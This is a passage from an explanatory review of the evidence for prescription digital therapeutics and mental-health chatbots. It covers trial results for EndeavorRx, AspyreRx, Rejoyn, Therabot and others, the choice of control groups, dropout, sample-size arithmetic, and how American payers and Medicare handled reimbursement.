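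Kollins and colleagues also had parents and clinicians rate the children's ADHD symptoms, problems in daily life, and skills such as planning and self-control. Both groups improved over the four weeks, but the EndeavorRx children did not improve significantly more than the others on any of the planned comparisons. An unplanned analysis found that more of the EndeavorRx children had crossed a threshold for improvement in daily life, but the result was barely significant, and researchers who try enough thresholds will usually find one that gives a significant result.

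With 348 children, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 on the ratings, so it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 or 0.2. It would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.8, which is roughly what stimulant medication achieves on clinicians' ratings. The result is therefore compatible with a slight benefit in daily life, but not with one large enough for the game to replace medication. Kollins and colleagues wrote that their results were not enough to recommend the game as an alternative to established treatments.

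When the FDA announced that it had authorized EndeavorRx, it cited several studies with more than 600 children in total, the improvement in attention, and the value of a non-drug option. In STARS-ADHD, the side effects were mild, mainly frustration and headache, and none was serious. The FDA has to weigh probable benefits against probable risks, so it can reasonably accept a small benefit when the risks are this small.

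The FDA also kept the authorized claim narrow. The game is meant to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing", and its label includes a warning that children may not show benefits in typical behavioural symptoms, such as hyperactivity. This accurately reflects the trial. The head of the FDA's device centre was less careful in the announcement, calling EndeavorRx a non-drug option for improving symptoms associated with ADHD, although the parents' and clinicians' ratings had not shown that improvement.

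Evans, Beauchaine and colleagues (2021), psychologists who study ADHD, argued in a review that clinicians should not take the FDA's decision as evidence that the game treats the disorder. Doctors diagnose ADHD from how a child behaves at home and at school, and families seek treatment because of problems with homework, friends and rules. A score on a dull computer task matters to them only if it goes along with changes in that behavior and those problems. In earlier research on computerized attention and memory training, children often improved on tasks like the ones they practised without much change in their daily lives.

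There are decent replies to this criticism. A computer produces the TOVA scores, so a parent's hopes cannot affect them directly, whereas parents' ratings often improve with any treatment, including a word game. Akili did not invent the test, and Albitar and colleagues list a version of it among the products the FDA has authorized to help doctors diagnose ADHD. Four weeks may also be too short for better attention to show up in schoolwork.

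But a test that helps diagnose a disorder may not be a good measure of whether a treatment works. EndeavorRx and the TOVA both ask a child to respond quickly to some things on a screen and ignore others, so some of the improvement in test scores could come from practicing that skill. The critics have the stronger case on whether the game treats ADHD, but the FDA's narrow claim about test scores is well supported.

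The FDA extended EndeavorRx to ages 13 to 17 in 2023 and cleared the over-the-counter version in 2024 (Albitar et al.). Akili's main trials behind those decisions, in adolescents and adults, had no control group. Participants' attention scores improved, but people often do better on a test the second time they take it, so the trials could not show how much of the improvement came from the treatment.

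An AI developer whose model scores higher on medical exam questions is in much the same position as Akili was with its attention test.

### AspyreRx: a modest fall in blood sugar

AspyreRx, from Better Therapeutics, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to adults with type 2 diabetes. Its lessons address the beliefs and habits that make it hard to change diet, exercise more or take medicine regularly. The endpoint of its pivotal trial was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. A laboratory measures HbA1c, so the result does not depend on how patients describe their own health.

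Hsia and colleagues (2022, *Diabetes Care*) randomly assigned 669 adults to AspyreRx or to a control app without the therapy. Both groups continued to receive ordinary diabetes care. Average HbA1c started a little above 8%, compared with the 7% or so that many patients aim for. After 90 days, it had fallen by 0.28 percentage points in the AspyreRx group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41) and risen by 0.11 in the control group (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.23). The difference of 0.39 points was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

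AspyreRx lowered HbA1c by somewhat less than half as much as metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, which lowers it by about one point. The FDA has commonly accepted a new diabetes drug as close enough to an older one if its effect was smaller by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 points. By that standard, the effect of AspyreRx is about the smallest that matters clinically. It could still be worthwhile, since the patients were already receiving other treatment and the app has few side effects.

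Patients who completed more lessons had larger falls in HbA1c, but they may already have been taking better care of their diabetes. The difference between the randomized groups is firmer evidence. Ninety days was too short to show whether patients would keep their glucose down for years, which would protect their eyes, kidneys and nerves.

### Rejoyn: a result that depended on whom one counted

Otsuka and Click Therapeutics developed Rejoyn for adults who still have symptoms of depression while taking an antidepressant. Over six weeks, patients complete short therapy lessons and a memory exercise in which they look at a series of faces and try to remember the emotions they showed. The exercise is meant to train brain networks involved in controlling emotion.

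The companies tested it in the Mirai trial, with 386 adults aged 22 to 64. The control group used a sham app with a memory task that did not involve emotional faces. The primary endpoint was the change after six weeks on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, on which a clinician scores symptoms from 0 to 60.

Whether the Rejoyn trial succeeded depends on which patients the analysis includes. In the intention-to-treat analysis, patients using Rejoyn improved by about 1.8 points more than those using the sham, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). In a modified population that excluded some randomized patients, the difference was about 2.1 points and was significant (p = 0.02).

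These two results are nearly the same, and falling on either side of 0.05 does not make one a failure and the other a success. Both suggest a small benefit, but neither rules out an effect close to zero. The intention-to-treat result deserves more weight because it compares the groups as they were randomized.

The FDA still cleared Rejoyn as an addition to antidepressants, so it evidently did not regard the missed threshold as decisive. The special controls that apply to reSET and its successors require clinical data, but they do not require a trial to meet its primary endpoint in every population. Rejoyn's low risk probably also helped it get cleared. In drug trials, antidepressants typically beat placebo by two or three points on this scale, so an extra two points from an app would be welcome if the effect is real, which a second trial could test.

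### Two more from Click: migraine and schizophrenia

CT-132 is Click's app for preventing episodic migraine, which the FDA authorized in April 2025 for use alongside other treatment. In its pivotal trial, more than 500 adults used either CT-132 or a sham app for twelve weeks. The primary endpoint was the change in monthly migraine days, which fell by about three with CT-132 and about two with the sham. The difference of about one day a month is modest, but it is easy to understand and matters directly to patients.

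*The Composite Digital Therapeutic Index (cDTI)* (Lakhan, 2025) classed the trial of CT-132, a migraine app from Lakhan's employer, as the strongest kind of evidence because neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had the real app. Lakhan put adherence at 89.7% and found no side effects attributed to the treatment. The index multiplies four numbers, which represent the size of the effect, how much patients used the app, the quality of the trial and safety. CT-132 scored 0.296 and reSET-O, another app, scored 0.023. This scoring method exaggerates the difference between them by making CT-132 look almost thirteen times as good.

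Most of that difference comes from the scoring rules. Lakhan halves an effect size if the result is not significant and raises it by up to 15% if the result is highly significant. Without these adjustments, the effect sizes are about 0.3 for CT-132 and 0.18 for reSET-O, a ratio of less than two. He also cut reSET-O's score by a fifth because he found no systematic safety data, although according to the FDA's summary on Innolitics' site, the researchers monitored adverse events and found no difference between the groups. CT-132 probably has the better trial, but a doctor or an insurer can't learn much about either app from a single score that combines different diseases, endpoints and control groups. AI leaderboards that merge many benchmarks into one number have a similar weakness.

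CT-155, now sold as Motivista, is for people with schizophrenia who have negative symptoms, such as a loss of motivation or pleasure. Antipsychotic drugs do little for these symptoms. Click and its partner, the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, tested CT-155 in CONVOKE, a 16-week trial with more than 400 adults already taking antipsychotics. The control group used another app. The primary endpoint was the motivation and pleasure part of a scale that clinicians rate by asking patients what they have been doing and what they have enjoyed or looked forward to.

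The companies announced in 2025 that the trial had met this endpoint, and the FDA cleared the app the following July. The endpoint was sensible because the interview covers the symptoms themselves rather than performance on a computer task, though it still relies on what patients tell the interviewer. The most useful next step would be to find out whether patients also see more of their friends, find work or manage better on their own, and whether any gain outlasts the sixteen weeks.

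### The trials side by side

The endpoints in the table range from blood tests to patients' own reports, so readers cannot rank the products by their results. Each difference is between a product and its control group.

| Product | People and length | Control | Primary endpoint | Result | Main thing left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET | 507 adults, 12 weeks | Usual therapy, no vouchers | Abstinence in weeks 9–12; time to dropout | Abstinence 29.7% v 16.0% (odds ratio 2.22, 1.24 to 3.99); dropout 27.8% v 36.5% (p = 0.03) | How much was due to the vouchers |
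| reSET-O | 170 adults, 12 weeks | Buprenorphine and vouchers | Longest abstinence, by the FDA's summary | Benefit not established; dropout 17.6% v 31.6% (p = 0.02) | Whether it reduces drug use in ordinary care |
| Somryst | 303 adults, 9 weeks, followed for a year | Website about sleep | Insomnia severity and two sleep-diary measures | Better on all three (p < 0.001 for severity) | Whether the phone app does as well as the browser version |
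| Somryst (GoodNight) | 1,149 adults, 9 weeks, followed for 18 months | General health website | Depression symptoms | Insomnia score 5.7 points lower at 9 weeks (p < 0.0001), 4.3 at 6 months | Results for the many who left the study |
| EndeavorRx | 348 children, 4 weeks | Word game | TOVA attention score | 0.88 points better (0.24 to 1.49); symptom ratings no different | Whether children do better at home or school |
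| AspyreRx | 669 adults, 90 days | App without the therapy | HbA1c | 0.39 points lower (p < 0.0001) | Whether the fall lasts for years |
| Rejoyn | 386 adults, 6 weeks | Sham app | Clinician-rated depression | About 1.8 points better in everyone randomized (p = 0.057); 2.1 in a narrower group (p = 0.02) | Whether a second trial would confirm it |
| CT-132 | More than 500 adults, 12 weeks | Sham app | Migraine days per month | About one day fewer; effect size about 0.3 | Whether the benefit continues after 12 weeks |
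| CT-155 | More than 400 adults, 16 weeks | Another app | Clinician-rated motivation and pleasure | Endpoint met, by the companies' announcement | Whether daily life improves |

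## Comparison groups and dropout: why effects in trials exceed effects in use

People who start using an app for depression often improve for reasons that have little to do with the app. Depression, like insomnia, may ease by itself after a bad spell. People may also improve because they expect to, because daily reminders make them think about their habits, or because a researcher takes an interest in them. A control group removes one of these causes from the result only if the cause affects both groups equally. With a weak control, the measured effect of the product includes the effects of several of these causes.

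| Control | What the control group gets | What it removes | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Nothing until the trial ends | Natural recovery, effects of filling in questionnaires | Expectation, attention, reminders, contact with staff |
| Usual care | Whatever their clinic or doctor normally offers | Also the effect of ordinary treatment | Expectation, extra time and attention |
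| Education | A leaflet or website about the condition | Also the effect of receiving some information | Expectation, if people can tell it is not the treatment |
| Sham app | A similar app without the supposed active part | Also expectation, routine and time on the phone | The active part, or a sham that fooled nobody |
| Active treatment | Another treatment that probably works | Most of what treatments have in common | One treatment being better than the other |

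Comparing a product with a waiting list can exaggerate its effect. People who expect treatment in two months may put off looking for help elsewhere, and so do worse than if they had never joined the trial. If the comparison group gets an active treatment instead, a tie is hard to interpret because both treatments may have worked or neither may have.

Expectation could account for a fair amount. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* cites an analysis of 12,722 psychotherapy patients in 81 groups, in which those who expected more improvement at the start did better (r = 0.18, equivalent to d = 0.36). Some of this correlation is probably not causal, since people with milder problems have more reason for optimism.

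### How much the control changes the result

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, give some idea of how much the control group matters. *The efficacy of smartphone-based mental health interventions for depressive symptoms* (Firth et al., 2017) found an effect of 0.56 when the control group got nothing and 0.22 when it got some other activity or treatment. These figures, like most pooled effects below, are a version of *d* adjusted for small samples. *Mobile Apps for Mental Health Issues*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, describes a similar pattern for anxiety.

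A much larger analysis, *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024), later pooled 176 trials. The average effect was 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for generalized anxiety, according to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*. About 60% of the trials compared the app with a waiting list or another inactive control, 23% with a placebo app and 11% with usual care. *Apps for depression and anxiety*, a post on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, points out that effects were larger against inactive controls than against placebo apps or usual care. So the average of 0.28 for depression is probably higher than the effect of an app's specific content.

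In eight comparisons of apps with active treatments, such as face-to-face therapy, the difference for depression was close to zero (−0.08, p = 0.34). This is encouraging, but eight comparisons are too few to establish that apps work as well as a therapist.

The evidence on chatbots is less consistent. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials with 5,686 participants. For anxiety, the effect was smaller against active controls (0.18) than against passive ones (0.28), as expected. For depression, it was larger against active controls (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49). Neither difference was statistically significant.

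Despite this result, the type of control may still matter. Trials weren't randomly assigned a type of control, so those with active controls may also have differed in their patients, length or chatbots. Reviewers also label controls inconsistently. Gong and colleagues counted usual care and placebo programs as active controls, while Kulke and colleagues (2025) counted sham apps as inactive in the review that *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms* summarizes. To interpret a pooled effect, readers have to look up what the control groups did.

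The same pattern appears in therapy without software. *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems* reports an effect of 0.71 in trials that compared therapy with a waiting list and 0.21 in trials that compared it with active treatments.

People given sham apps improve too. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* found small to moderate improvement in their depression, and *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* found the same for anxiety. Some researchers call this improvement the digital placebo effect, although it is measured from the start of the trial and so includes natural recovery as well as any placebo effect. Separating the two would take a trial with both a sham group and an untreated group.

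### Therabot against a waiting list

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reported the first randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on a large language model. Researchers at Dartmouth College had trained the model further on dialogues written by clinicians and based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, presented results from this preparation at an FDA advisory meeting in 2025. According to his slides, *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, clinical experts rated more than 85% of the model's replies in simulated conversations as appropriate. The figure for an earlier version, trained on transcripts of real therapy, was less than 15%.

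The researchers recruited 210 adults across the US through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of these, 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalized anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and for the next four weeks they could use it without prompts.

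The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that average depression scores, on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 points after eight. For anxiety, the effect size was 0.84 at four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 at eight. For concerns about weight, it was 0.82 at four weeks (0.26 to 1.37) and 0.63 at eight (0.07 to 1.18).

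Jacobson's slides report an effect of 0.90 on depression. The average changes suggest an effect of about 0.6, since the groups differed by 3.5 points at four weeks and the standard deviation of the changes was about 6. The higher figure may come from the trial's statistical model. Even an effect of 0.6 would be about twice the average for mental health apps.

Heinz and colleagues note that a fall of five points on the depression questionnaire is clinically meaningful, and the Therabot group's scores fell by more than that. But the waiting-list group improved by over 40% as much, and the 3.5-point difference between the groups is below the threshold.

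About 95% of participants with access to Therabot tried it, and they averaged 260 messages, 24 days of use and a little over six hours in total. They rated their working relationship with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Only seven people left the study.

Staff read every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if something was wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it gave medical advice. Thirteen corrections in about 26,000 messages is a low rate, but at the same rate per person, a service with a million users would need more than 100,000. Few companies would have staff read every conversation. The trial tested Therabot under close human supervision, so it is weak evidence of how safe Therabot would be without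 it.

Comparing Therabot with a waiting list leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and they reported their own symptoms. Those who had it may have felt better because they expected to, because of the daily prompts, because they were writing about their feelings, or because of what Therabot said. The Mental Elf also points out that about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment. This is a smaller problem, since random assignment should have spread those people roughly evenly between the groups. A larger one is that all the participants had answered an advertisement for the study and about 60% had a university degree, so the results may not apply to people who are less keen on using a therapy chatbot.

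Heinz and colleagues themselves called for a trial with an active control.

### Chatbots against stronger controls

A later trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. It divided 147 adults into three groups for three weeks. The first used ChatMind, a chatbot designed to deliver a short, goal-focused form of therapy. The second talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, for at least ten minutes three times a week. The third only filled in questionnaires.

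Both chatbots beat the questionnaires on the main depression scale, ChatMind by 0.47 and ChatGPT by 0.44, a difference of 0.03 between them. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

The trial may have been too small to show whether ChatMind works better than ChatGPT. With 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, it would probably have missed any advantage smaller than about half a standard deviation. The participants were also not in psychiatric treatment, so many had limited room to improve. Still, if the trial had compared ChatMind only with the untreated group, ChatMind's designers could have credited the therapy method with an improvement that a general assistant matched.

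Both chatbots may also have done little beyond raising expectations. *Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control* (Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr, 2026) reports two trials of very short programs that suggest how much people can improve with almost any plausible help. In the first, 916 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety spent 10 to 20 minutes on an online lesson supported by trial evidence, a library of popular mental health videos, articles and infographics, or their own web search. Distress fell by about 0.40 standard deviations over eight weeks, and no two groups differed by as much as 0.15. In the second, 431 lonely adults improved by 0.53 standard deviations, again with only trivial differences between the lesson and its controls.

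Neither trial had an untreated group, so most of the improvement may have been natural recovery. A company that had tested the lesson without a control group could still have advertised an effect of 0.40.

Pooled effects for AI chatbots are well below Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an effect of 0.40 on depression in ten trials and almost none on anxiety (0.03) in eight. In the editorial *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis of 39 trials that found effects of 0.28 to 0.31. They ask researchers who report much larger effects to provide correspondingly rigorous evidence. They also want controls that match a product's structure, credibility and demands on attention, which a waiting list does not do.

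### Should digital therapeutics have to beat a sham?

Some researchers want prescription apps held to the same standard as drugs. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* argues that a prescription product should face the most rigorous test available, so doctors should expect a trial against a sham app. The researchers built a sham app that looked like a treatment. All but one of the people who tried it believed it was real, and their depression and quality of life did not change significantly. These results are encouraging, but the lack of a significant change in a preliminary study is weak evidence that an app does nothing.

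*Applying Evidence-Based Medicine Standards to Digital Tools* (2025) argues more generally that treatments for the same condition should meet the same standard, whether they are drugs, talking therapies or software. This principle is attractive but doesn't settle whether an app should be tested against a sham. Drug trials routinely use placebo pills, while patients in trials of talking therapy nearly always know which treatment they are getting. A trial of an app that delivers therapy could reasonably follow either precedent.

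Lutz and Ayearst, who have worked on close to a dozen sham apps between them, are much less enthusiastic about shams. *Placebos and ethics in digital therapeutics* (2026), their paper, describes two ways shams fail.

The first is that the sham helps people. Lutz and Ayearst give an example that is evidently the EndeavorRx trial. They suggest that the word game may help a child with ADHD because it is regular, focused play without distractions. If so, the lack of a difference in symptoms could mean that both games helped.

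The second is that patients recognize the sham. In a schizophrenia trial, the control app showed little more than a timer. Afterwards, 78% of the treatment group correctly guessed which app they had, compared with 38% of the sham group. Lutz and Ayearst call this substantial unblinding, but it was less severe than those figures suggest. Up to 62% of the sham group may have thought they had the real app, and with a perfect sham that share would be the same in both groups. The gap was at least 16 percentage points, enough to bias the result somewhat. Some patients may also have guessed correctly because the real app was helping them.

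Developing a sham can take months and use money that small companies could spend on making the product easier to use. Lutz and Ayearst would therefore give more weight to engagement and to benefit in ordinary use when a product is low-risk or supplements other treatment. Patients notice whether they sleep better but, as Lutz and Ayearst observe, they "do not experience placebo-adjusted effect sizes."

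A patient who sleeps better can't tell whether the app was responsible. If the comparison word game helps children with ADHD as much as EndeavorRx does, families should know, because word games are cheap and need no prescription. Engagement is not a benefit in itself, since people can spend hours on their phones without gaining anything from it.

The right control probably depends on the claim. A company that says its exercise trains a particular brain function should have to show that its app works better than a sham without that exercise. If a company says only that patients do better when their clinic offers the app, a randomized comparison with usual care could be enough. The measured effect would include the placebo effect, but so would the benefit to patients. Lutz and Ayearst have a good case against requiring shams everywhere, but their case for accepting engagement in place of a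 control group is much weaker.

### Why a sham chatbot is hard to build

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* describes a placebo app that replaced coaching with attention tests, memory tests and questionnaires. This substitution works when the active part of the treatment is a separate exercise. In a therapy chatbot, the conversation is the treatment, and nobody knows which parts of it matter, so it is unclear what a placebo should replace.

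A sham chatbot that keeps the warm, attentive replies but leaves out the therapy techniques is still an effective treatment if people improve mainly because something responds patiently to their problems. If the sham talks only about films and the weather, a depressed person who mentions a divorce and gets a question about films will soon realize which version they have, particularly if they have used ChatGPT.

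Language models make a sham control harder to design. A model told to avoid therapy may still give good advice when a user asks for it. Because its replies vary, researchers can't check all of the sham's content in advance, as they could with a fixed set of lessons. The model must also respond properly when a user mentions suicide, so it can't be inert in that exchange.

Comparing a therapy chatbot with a general assistant, as Kuta and colleagues did, avoids most of these problems. The comparison can't show whether either product beats a placebo, but it is useful to anyone considering paying for the therapy chatbot, because most of its potential users can already get a general assistant free.

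### Stronger controls need larger trials

A stronger control usually leaves a smaller difference to detect. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n ≈ 16 / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the 5% significance level. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance in standard errors and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. The rule assumes an outcome measured on a scale, the same standard deviation in both groups and no missing results.

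| Effect size (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 178 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

Kaveladze and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to detect an effect of 0.20. The rule gives 400.

The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so halving the effect quadruples the number. A company that expects its chatbot to beat a waiting list by 0.8 standard deviations and a sham by 0.3 needs 50 people for the waiting-list trial and 356 for the sham trial. For the sham trial, it must also build the sham and accept a greater risk of an embarrassing result. This helps explain why waiting lists are so common. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) examined 169 app trials with 167 comparison groups, of which 60 were waiting lists and another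 20 received nothing.

Missing results further increase the number of people a trial must recruit. If a quarter of participants never complete the final questionnaire, a trial that needs results from 178 people per group has to recruit about 237 per group.

### Dropout in trials and in ordinary use

"Dropout" can mean that people stop answering a trial's questionnaires, which makes the trial less reliable, or that they stop using the product, which makes it less useful. Someone can delete an app and still fill in the final questionnaire, as a researcher would want.

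In the trials that Kraiss and colleagues pooled, 28.0% of people in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups had dropped out by the end of treatment, after an average of six weeks. Gong and colleagues found an average dropout rate of 22% in chatbot trials. The share of people who finished the program ranged from 2.8% to 94%. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

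Use is far lower outside trials. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used data from a panel of phone users to track popular mental health apps. For the median app, 3.9% of people who installed it still opened it after 15 days, and 3.3% after 30. Jacobson also describes most users leaving within days in his slides, and he considers this the critical flaw of digital therapeutics.

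These figures are not directly comparable with completion rates in trials, because many people install a free app out of curiosity, and a patient with a prescription is probably more committed. But researchers also do a lot to keep people involved in trials. Therabot's users got daily prompts, and Kuta and colleagues sent email reminders twice a week. Trial staff can usually help someone who can't log in.

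Patients with a prescription had less help than trial participants. *Sentiment and Thematic Analysis of User Reviews for FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2025) covers 247 app-store reviews of seven products, including EndeavorRx, reSET-O and Rejoyn. About 62% gave one or two stars. Complaints included access codes that didn't work, waiting lists, crashes and boredom. People who write reviews are often unusually annoyed or pleased, so the percentage is weak evidence about the typical patient. The complaints are still informative, because a patient who cannot log in gets no benefit from a treatment that did well in a trial.

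van Mierlo (2025), in *From Efficacy to Scale*, argues that the field went wrong by treating software like a pill, with a full course that everyone ought to finish. Some people stop because they feel better. Van Mierlo, who founded a digital health company, wants developers to publish dropout data openly and run many quick experiments on how to keep people involved, as large websites do. This is sensible provided that somebody also checks whether the extra use helps. Van Mierlo accepts that clinical trials remain essential.

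The evidence that more use leads to better results is weaker than developers often suggest. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* found 28 relevant studies, of which only 13 reported enough data to pool. Another seven reported no significant link but didn't give the figures, so an average that leaves them out will probably be too high. Even a strong link might arise because people who are recovering have more energy to use an app.

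### Counting only the people who stayed

This problem is worst in studies of ordinary use that have no control group and include only people who kept using the product. Suppose 1,000 people download an app that does nothing. Over two months, 500 of them get better anyway and 500 don't. People who feel better are more likely to continue, so 40% of the first 500 are still using the app at the end, compared with 10% of the others. That leaves 200 people who improved and 50 who didn't, so the company can truthfully report that 80% of its continuing users got better.

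A larger sample doesn't help, because the figure would still be 80% with a million downloads, though it would look more impressive. Birk and colleagues warn that studies of whoever happens to be using a product may raise more questions than they answer.

Randomized trials can have the same fault if researchers analyse only those who finished. Researchers did this in 16 of the 29 chatbot trials in the analysis by Gong and colleagues. Kuta and colleagues noticed that people were leaving the ChatMind group faster than the others, and they based their main results on everyone they had assigned to a group.

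### What low use does to an effect

Suppose a health system offers a tool to all its patients with depression. A quarter of them use it, and those who do improve by 0.4 standard deviations more than they would have without it. The intention-to-treat effect is

0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1

By the sample-size rule, a trial needs 100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.4 and 1,600 to detect an effect of 0.1. Cutting use to a quarter makes the trial 4² = 16 times larger. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

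- People who don't use the tool gain nothing from the offer.
- Nobody in the control group uses the tool or an equivalent.
- The standard deviation is about the same in both groups.
- Researchers measure the outcome for everyone, including people who never open the tool.

The second assumption is doubtful for AI assistants. If 10% of the control group use one on their own and benefit equally, the difference in use between the groups is only 15 percentage points. The effect falls to 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, and the trial needs more than 4,400 people per group.

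The amount of use also varies widely. Birk and colleagues cite phone data from more than 6,000 young Americans, whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, while a small group spent more than 40 minutes. The average effect in such a population could hide a large benefit, or serious harm, among the heaviest users.

Under the same assumptions, researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share who used the tool: 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. This avoids comparing keen users with everybody else, but it doesn't make a small trial sufficient, because dividing by 0.25 also makes the confidence interval four times as wide.

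A cheaper design is to let people try the tool for a week or two and randomly assign only those still using it to keep it or lose it. If continued use improves their outcomes by 0.4 standard deviations, 100 people per group would be enough, provided nearly all those who keep the tool go on using it. The result would apply only to people who still use the tool after the first week or two, so a health system would still have to find out how many of its patients do.

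## How American payers responded, and why companies failed

An insurer that buys a course of software treatment usually pays the same for a patient who quits after one lesson as for one who finishes. Low use therefore wastes insurers' money, which is one reason they wanted evidence that the FDA had not required.

### What payers ask

The FDA asks whether a product's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Payers also want to know whether it is worth its price. In a quarterly filing that CapEdge (2022) reproduces, Pear warned investors that FDA authorization did not oblige anyone to pay. After authorization, a company still had to satisfy payers on five points:

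- Added benefit: the payer already covers counselling or medication and wants to know what the app adds.
- Lasting effect: a trial of nine or twelve weeks says little about the following year, when most of the savings would have to come.
- Net cost: the payer subtracts any savings on other care from the price of the app.
- A billing code: clinics and pharmacies put codes on their claims, and an insurer cannot easily process a claim for something that has no code.
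- A benefit category: the treatment must be a kind of thing that the plan, or the law behind it, allows the payer to cover.

Tai and colleagues compare several ways companies tried to get paid. Many wanted insurers to pay for apps as they pay for brand-name drugs. That meant persuading pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers and negotiate rebates with manufacturers, but they were slow to support apps. A company could instead bill for its app as a device, but a single billing code covered all behavioural therapy apps, which left little room to charge more for a better one. Or it could make the app part of a clinician's service. Billing codes for such services already existed, but the services paid less and took up clinicians' time.

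The remaining option was to charge patients. Pear offered Somryst to the public for about $899, a hard price to defend when other sleep apps cost little or nothing. Tom Cassels, a digital health consultant, pointed out in Managed Healthcare Executive's *What Does Pear Therapeutics' Bankruptcy Mean for PDTs?* (2023) that people could also learn Somryst's techniques from a book.

### Medicare had no category for an app

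Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, can pay only for things in categories set by law. Its drug benefit covers drugs and biological products. Its equipment benefit covers durable objects, such as wheelchairs, that are generally of no use to a healthy person. A phone does not qualify because healthy people use phones too, and an app on the patient's own phone is not equipment. Medicare therefore could not pay for a prescribed app, however good the evidence for it was.

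This also affected people too young for Medicare. Pear told investors that private insurers tend to follow the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. In 2022 CMS created a billing code for prescription digital behavioural therapy, but a code only identifies a product on a claim. AIS Health's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics* reported that Medicare still did not cover the apps a year later. Two senators introduced a bill to change the law in March 2023, the month before Pear's bankruptcy.

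The agency later found a way to pay without a new law. Since January 2025, Medicare has treated some apps as supplies that a clinician provides during treatment. One code (G0552) pays for the app and getting the patient started. Two others (G0553 and G0554) pay for the time the clinician spends each month reviewing the patient's data and discussing progress, in 20-minute blocks. At first the codes applied only to the FDA category that reSET had opened. In January 2026 Medicare extended them to the category for ADHD apps, which began with EndeavorRx.

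The codes have limits. The clinic has to buy the app and then claim the money back, and Medicare's regional contractors decide how much to pay. A clinic that does not know what its contractor will pay risks losing money on every patient. The codes also exclude apps for physical illnesses, such as AspyreRx for diabetes. And since EndeavorRx is for children, few of whom are on Medicare, the 2026 extension may matter mostly as an example to other insurers.

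### What independent reviewers concluded

Two nonprofit organizations tried to work out whether such products were worth their cost. Tice, Whittington and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Health Technologies as an Adjunct to Medication Assisted Therapy*, reviewed reSET-O and two other apps, Connections and DynamiCare, for ICER. Only reSET-O had enough evidence to estimate its value.

They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5. Their model followed patients on addiction medication for five years, with and without the app. Pear gave its average price after discounts as $1,219, against a list price of $1,665. Patients with the app needed slightly less of other kinds of care, so the total cost rose by only $774 per patient. The gain in health was 0.00637 QALYs, or a little over two days in full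 health. The cost per QALY was therefore

$774 / 0.00637 ≈ $121,500

ICER commonly regards $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY as acceptable, so on these figures the price was defensible. But the trial lasted only twelve weeks, and the model's result depended almost entirely on what happened afterwards. Tice and colleagues assumed that, after the twelve weeks, patients who had used the app would leave treatment at the same rate as other patients. The app group would therefore keep most of its early lead and spend about one extra month on medication over the five years. When they counted only the twelve weeks of the trial, the app added 0.00204 QALYs, or less than a day of full health, for an extra $1,115, which is about $547,000 per QALY.

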